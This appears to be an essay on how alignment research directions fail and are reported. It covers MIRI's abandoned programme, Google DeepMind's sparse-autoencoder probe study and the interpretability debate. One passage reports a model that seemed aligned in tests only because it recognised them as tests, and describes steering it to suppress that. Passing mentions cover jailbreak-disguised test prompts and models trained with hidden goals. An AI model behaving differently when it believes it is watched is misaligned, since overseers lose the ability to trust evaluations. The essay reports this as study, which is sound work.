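| 30 June 2028 | The detector scores at least 0.85 on every model | If it falls short, the reviewers repeat the test in December |
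| 31 December 2028 | The detector reaches 0.85, if it missed in June | A second miss closes the direction |
| 30 November 2029 | The detector scores at least 0.95 on every model, including one released after the team had fixed its method | The direction has succeeded, or it closes |

Two outside reviewers make each decision. They did not choose the direction, receive the same fee whatever they decide, and have no rival project that would get the money. They ask everyone who has left the team for an updated probability. They can delay a closure once, for up to three months, if something unrelated to the research has held up the work, and they must give the reason in writing.

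The team can propose a different milestone only before anyone has seen the scores for it. The original milestone stays on file, and the reviewers record whether the team would have met it. This should prevent the confusion that arose at ARPA-E between projects that recovered and projects whose targets changed.

If the direction closes, the staff receive six months' pay to write up the work and find new positions. The two years HHMI allows would be too generous in a field whose researchers expect very capable AI soon. The team hands over its code, its data and a list of the methods it tried, and gives its opinion of untried methods separately.

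The funder pays one named person to repeat the test every six months, using the best published methods and the newest open models. Work can restart if any method beats the team's final score on the hardest model by at least 0.05, or reaches 0.95 on every model. The new team then has to propose its own dates and thresholds. If no method has met either condition by 31 December 2031, the funder stops paying for the checks.

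## Reporting that a direction has failed: MIRI and Google DeepMind

When a team gives up on a research direction, how much others working on the same problem or thinking of starting can learn depends on what the team tells them. Two of the best-known announcements of this kind in alignment came from MIRI in December 2020 and from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. MIRI gave up on its main programme but published very little about the work itself. The Google DeepMind announcement is far more useful as evidence because the team published much more about its work, although it gave up less of it.

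### MIRI's 2017 programme

In 2017, MIRI began several research directions to look for new foundations for AI. Nate Soares wanted a practical way to build systems that people could align, without relying on gradient descent and the machine learning built around it. MIRI's brief public descriptions mentioned seeking new low-level foundations for optimisation, finding parts of cognition that could be very transparent, and experimenting with some specific alignment problems. MIRI (2019) added that much of its work was in Haskell, a programming language that suits people looking for clean abstractions.

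MIRI did not say how many people worked on these directions, but its staff size gives an upper limit. It had about 11 researchers at the end of 2017 and 20 by February 2020. If the team grew steadily, it did about 50 researcher-years of work from 2018 to 2020 across all its research. The new directions were its largest focus, but several researchers worked mainly on other things. If a third to two-thirds of the team's time went to the new directions, they took 17 to 33 researcher-years.

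MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, according to MIRI (2025). That is about $0.37 million per researcher, including the costs of support staff, workshops and relocating people during the pandemic. At that rate, the directions cost roughly $6 million to $12 million.

This effort is small compared with those in the earlier calculations. If a workable direction has a 1% chance of a breakthrough per researcher-year, this much failure lowers a 50% probability that the direction is workable only to between 42% and 46%. MIRI's leaders ended up much more pessimistic than that, so they must have relied mostly on what they had seen of the work.

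### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. His evidence was that he felt less confused each week. He might realise, for example, that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already, but expected some "reasonably soon". MIRI thought more staff would speed up the work and planned to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021.

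A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. The work was too slow for the field's deadline, and Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, a hard domain or a flawed theory.

The two reports don't contradict each other, because researchers can become less confused about a problem without getting much closer to solving it. But in 2019 Soares did not say what the exciting results would look like or when he expected them, so nobody outside MIRI could have told by mid-2020 that his prediction was going wrong. The vagueness probably made this harder to notice inside MIRI too.

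Money may have affected what MIRI reported, though not whether it stopped. The hopeful report was part of an appeal for $1 million in donations, although it admitted the disappointment. When MIRI published the second report, it had received about $6.4 million in support that year and was not holding a fundraiser. An organisation with less money might have waited longer before admitting failure.

The pandemic may have affected the timing. Many of the researchers had moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI thought this had shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of plan, the biggest being to abandon the 2017 directions.

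MIRI was less blunt in its newsletter, where it said that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling back the work. Someone who read only the newsletter would not have learned that the project's leaders considered it largely a failure.

### What outsiders can infer from private research

MIRI kept most of this research private by default, and its announcement did not describe the methods MIRI had tried or how they had failed. Outsiders can still be fairly confident that the programme did not work, because MIRI knew the research better than anyone and had strong reasons to want it to succeed.

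Outsiders can learn much less about the problem. If they give equal weight to each of the three causes Soares named, there is only a one-in-three chance that the difficulty of the domain was to blame, the cause that matters most to someone trying a different approach. If the theory was flawed, anyone with a similar theory should worry, but few people know what the theory was. Poor execution would be a reason to try again, but nobody outside MIRI knows enough to do so.

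MIRI's published work from the same period can't be used to judge the failed programme. In 2020 MIRI highlighted Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Both were separate from the failed programme, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

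The main drawback of secrecy is that another team could spend years on the same idea. A common reason for keeping alignment research private is that it might help people build more powerful AI. This reason is usually weaker for a failed method, although such a method can still contain a dangerous idea. MIRI could have shown its records to two or three trusted outsiders, who could have explained publicly why they thought the work failed, without revealing the methods. It could also have offered to warn anyone planning something similar.

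### MIRI's move away from technical research

Some MIRI staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the 2017 directions. MIRI later reported that it had continued to support those directions on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a better plan. Its total spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. It shifted its strategy in 2023, and in early 2024 it explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

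MIRI gave two reasons. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They also had more hope of persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, because policymakers and the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they had expected. Time also looked short. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence.

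Only the first reason is about whether alignment is tractable, and it depends heavily on the deadline. The second would have been a reason to move some people into policy even if the research had been going better. MIRI's change of strategy was therefore only partly a judgment on alignment research. One staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work could support regulation.

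At the end of 2025, MIRI still supported a "small amount" of technical alignment research, but its main teams worked on communications and governance. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, largely on governance. That research includes *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping access to today's safe applications. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* described a daily news service, media appearances and an article calling on the US government to lead a global halt.

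MIRI now spends about as much as it did at the height of its research programme, and the results of its current work are also hard to measure. In 2024 it called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", though better than any other plan it knew of. In 2025 it thought it was too early to assess the effect of its bestselling book with confidence, and it wanted to hire someone to measure which messages worked. When it launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the advertisement did not explain why superintelligence would threaten anyone. MIRI's donors have as much reason to ask for dated milestones now as they did in 2019.

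### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's announcement was about a much narrower subject, sparse autoencoders. At each layer, one version of Google's Gemma 2 represents a piece of text as a list of 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild that list accurately from only a few features. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the autoencoder for this model had 73,728 features and typically used between 80 and 320 at a time.

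Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, described the consequences in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He said the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but learned little in the first half of the year. It was improving reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores made the technique more useful. The team has not published how much total effort it spent, but if all eight people who wrote the March 2025 report worked on autoencoders for most of 2024, they put in six or seven researcher-years.

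The team then chose a task with clear answers, detecting whether a user's prompt was meant to cause harm. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful ones disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

One probe, a dense linear probe, could use all of the model's activity at one layer, while the others could use only a few autoencoder features. The others did worse on unfamiliar prompts, although Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better because they had less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The dense probe had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe with one feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on prompts like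 those in training but was clearly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap.

In another test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the original activity. The probe's AUC was about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information useful to the probe.

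The team pointed out that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have succeeded partly by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed this because one autoencoder feature responded to question marks, and they corrected the data before comparing the methods. The linear probe was therefore trained on data that an autoencoder had helped to fix, though the team thought they could have found the flaw in other ways.

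Like Soares, the researchers could not say exactly why their method had failed. The autoencoder might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which a better autoencoder could fix. It might also have represented misleading patterns in the data just as well as the real signal. Or "harmful intent" might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not isolate it. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true. Because they described their data and methods, others could test each one.

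At about the same time, other groups had found that autoencoders also did poorly at steering models, removing knowledge from them and detecting deception. In a comparison over many datasets, autoencoder probes won only rarely, mostly when many of the training labels were wrong. Some results were positive. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, although Smith and colleagues suspected that a better baseline would have removed it.

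The team cut back its research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool, and said the field had probably invested too much in them. It would consider returning to this research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the technique's main flaws. Publishing these conditions was useful, but they are too vague to check. A target such as beating linear probes on three of five named tasks would have been clearer.

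### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the team extended its conclusions beyond autoencoders. It moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering neural networks nearly in full. Instead, it began choosing problems that matter for AI safety, finding proxy tasks that it can measure on current models, and trying the simplest methods first. Its researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether they have found anything useful.

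Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model appeared perfectly aligned in tests, but only because it had detected that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts describing a test with its activity on prompts describing a real conversation. Subtracting the difference from its internal activity made the model less likely to detect that it was being tested, so the tests became informative again.

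The failure of sparse autoencoders supports only part of this change, because it is mainly evidence against one approach. The team also had reason to move because newer models show behaviour, such as recognising tests, that nobody could study properly a year earlier. As with MIRI's turn to policy, the alternative had become more attractive, so the pivot is weaker evidence against the old direction than it seems.

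### The case for continuing

That same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing messages, which reveals a little at a time and can mislead, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also argues that full understanding would be more likely to apply to future systems, or at least to give researchers warning before their methods stopped working.

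Gao also thinks the work has made measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in new models trained to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier circuit came from an existing model. Gao expects the methods could be extended to existing models, but admits that full understanding might not be possible.

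One reader replied that the ambitious goal is probably impossible, much as AI Frontiers had argued, and that a more modest version would hardly differ from pragmatic interpretability. Another thought ambitious work was promising if it could produce results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time is left for the research.

Gao says the strictest tests of interpretability give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Weaker tests can make a method look better than it is, as Korznikov and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders in 2026. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they held an important part at or near random values. The partly random versions did not do much worse on the usual tests, as they should have if those tests measured whether an autoencoder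 had learned real features.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether people or models can describe what features respond to | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence of success. They don't prove that trained autoencoders learn nothing real, because the partly random versions could also learn a good deal. Gao's circuits have to pass different tests, so the results don't apply to them directly, but it would be worth comparing them with random baselines too.

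Supporters of sparse autoencoders have a more specific reply to the negative results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know but are especially good at finding ones they don't. They say this explains why some studies succeed and others fail. Nanda drew a similar distinction from his own team's work, and the unexpected question-mark feature fits it well.

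But people drew this distinction after seeing many of the results, so it needs new tests that compare autoencoders with other methods of discovery. Simpler methods had already found similar flaws in datasets. The poor results on artificial data are another reason for doubt, because the few features that the autoencoders recovered were mainly the most common ones. A safety researcher looking for unknown concepts is probably more interested in rare ones, such as a plan to deceive. However, TopK, one of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, did much better than the rest. It found 43% of the features in that data, and 99.9% when all were equally common, so the problem may lie in particular designs rather than in autoencoders generally.

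Some critics of the pragmatic approach worry that a focus on task scores will displace efforts to understand models. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and the results are then compared with those of simple methods that don't require it. A project could reveal something true about how models work and still lose its funding because it did not improve a score. The Google DeepMind team answers that understanding can itself be the task. For example, one group of researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another group can try to discover it.

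This works well when somebody knows the right answer, but is harder to arrange for unanswered questions. Even so, the team's experience in early 2024 suggests that without such tasks, researchers can spend a lot of time and learn very little. A funder could reasonably support some ambitious interpretability research for longer than two weeks at a time, provided the researchers test their explanations against random baselines and make predictions that could turn out wrong.

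### Failures that nobody reports

MIRI and Google DeepMind were both secure enough to report failure. MIRI had already received enough money for the year, and the interpretability team belonged to a large company. Neither group disbanded. A university researcher who needs another grant or a small charity looking for its next donation has much more to lose. Negative results are also harder to publish. The Google DeepMind team released its findings as informal notes because it did not think they would make a good paper.

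If most teams don't report their failures, a direction looks more tractable than it is. Suppose ten teams try similar methods and two succeed. Both successful teams publish, but only two of the other eight do. A reader sees two successes and two failures and concludes that the methods work half the time, when they worked for a fifth of the teams. The reader also doesn't know about the work of the six teams that didn't publish.

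Silence can be evidence of failure if people know how often teams normally publish. Suppose a funder thinks a team is equally likely to be succeeding or failing. A successful team has an 80% chance of publishing something substantial within three years, and a failing one has a 25% chance, including any report of its failure. If the team publishes nothing substantial in that time, the chance that it is succeeding falls from 50% to 21%. This reasoning did not work for MIRI's private programme, because MIRI would probably have kept its results private whether or not the research was succeeding.

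A famous organisation's failure can also get too much attention. MIRI's announcement covered perhaps 17 to 33 researcher-years of work on one family of ideas, but readers can easily mistake it for a judgment on alignment research in general, especially since MIRI later made that judgment too.

Funders can correct some of this bias. They can publish a list of the projects they support, with the date each final report is due, so anyone can see which reports are missing. They can also hold back part of a grant until they receive the final report, and pay the same amount whether the project succeeded or failed.

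### What a useful report contains

The table lists what other researchers and funders need from an announcement of failure, and how much of it each team provided.

| Useful information | MIRI, December 2020 | Google DeepMind, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the direction | Budget for the whole organisation | Not stated |
| Methods tried | Brief descriptions of the aims | Models, data and methods |
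| What success would have looked like | Not stated | Matching or beating a simple baseline on new prompts |
| Results, including favourable ones | None from the private work | Scores, and an example of autoencoders being useful |
| Possible causes, with a probability for each | Three causes, no probabilities | Several causes, no probabilities |
| What has not failed | Many staff still had hope in the theory | The wider problem, and some uses of the technique |
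| What would restart the work | Not stated | General conditions |
| Advice for anyone who continues | None | Flaws to study and ways to study them |
| Date of a follow-up report | None | None |

Other researchers most need to know why the direction failed and what has not failed, because they need both to judge whether to avoid the problem or only the method. Probabilities are useful even when the team is unsure of the cause. Soares's uncertainty would have meant something quite different if he had put 80% on flawed theory than if he had put 80% on poor execution.

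A follow-up is also important when some of the work continues. MIRI reported in 2024 that it had supported the 2017 directions for another two years, but did not say what researchers had learned from the rescue attempts. Those attempts could have helped distinguish between the causes Soares named, since a team that corrected its early mistakes and still failed would have better evidence against the theory.

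Much of this is possible even when the research has to stay private. To use invented figures, MIRI could have reported that the directions had taken 25 researcher-years, that two of its five main ideas had failed in experiments and that it had never properly tested the other three. It could have given a 50% probability that the failure was due to flawed theory, 30% to poor execution and 20% to the difficulty of the domain, and promised to report on the rescue attempts by the end of 2022. Real figures of this kind would not have revealed any methods.

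Writing such a report might take two people a week, or about 0.04 researcher-years. If it has a 10% chance of saving another team one researcher-year, it saves 0.1 researcher-years on average, more than twice the time it takes to write.
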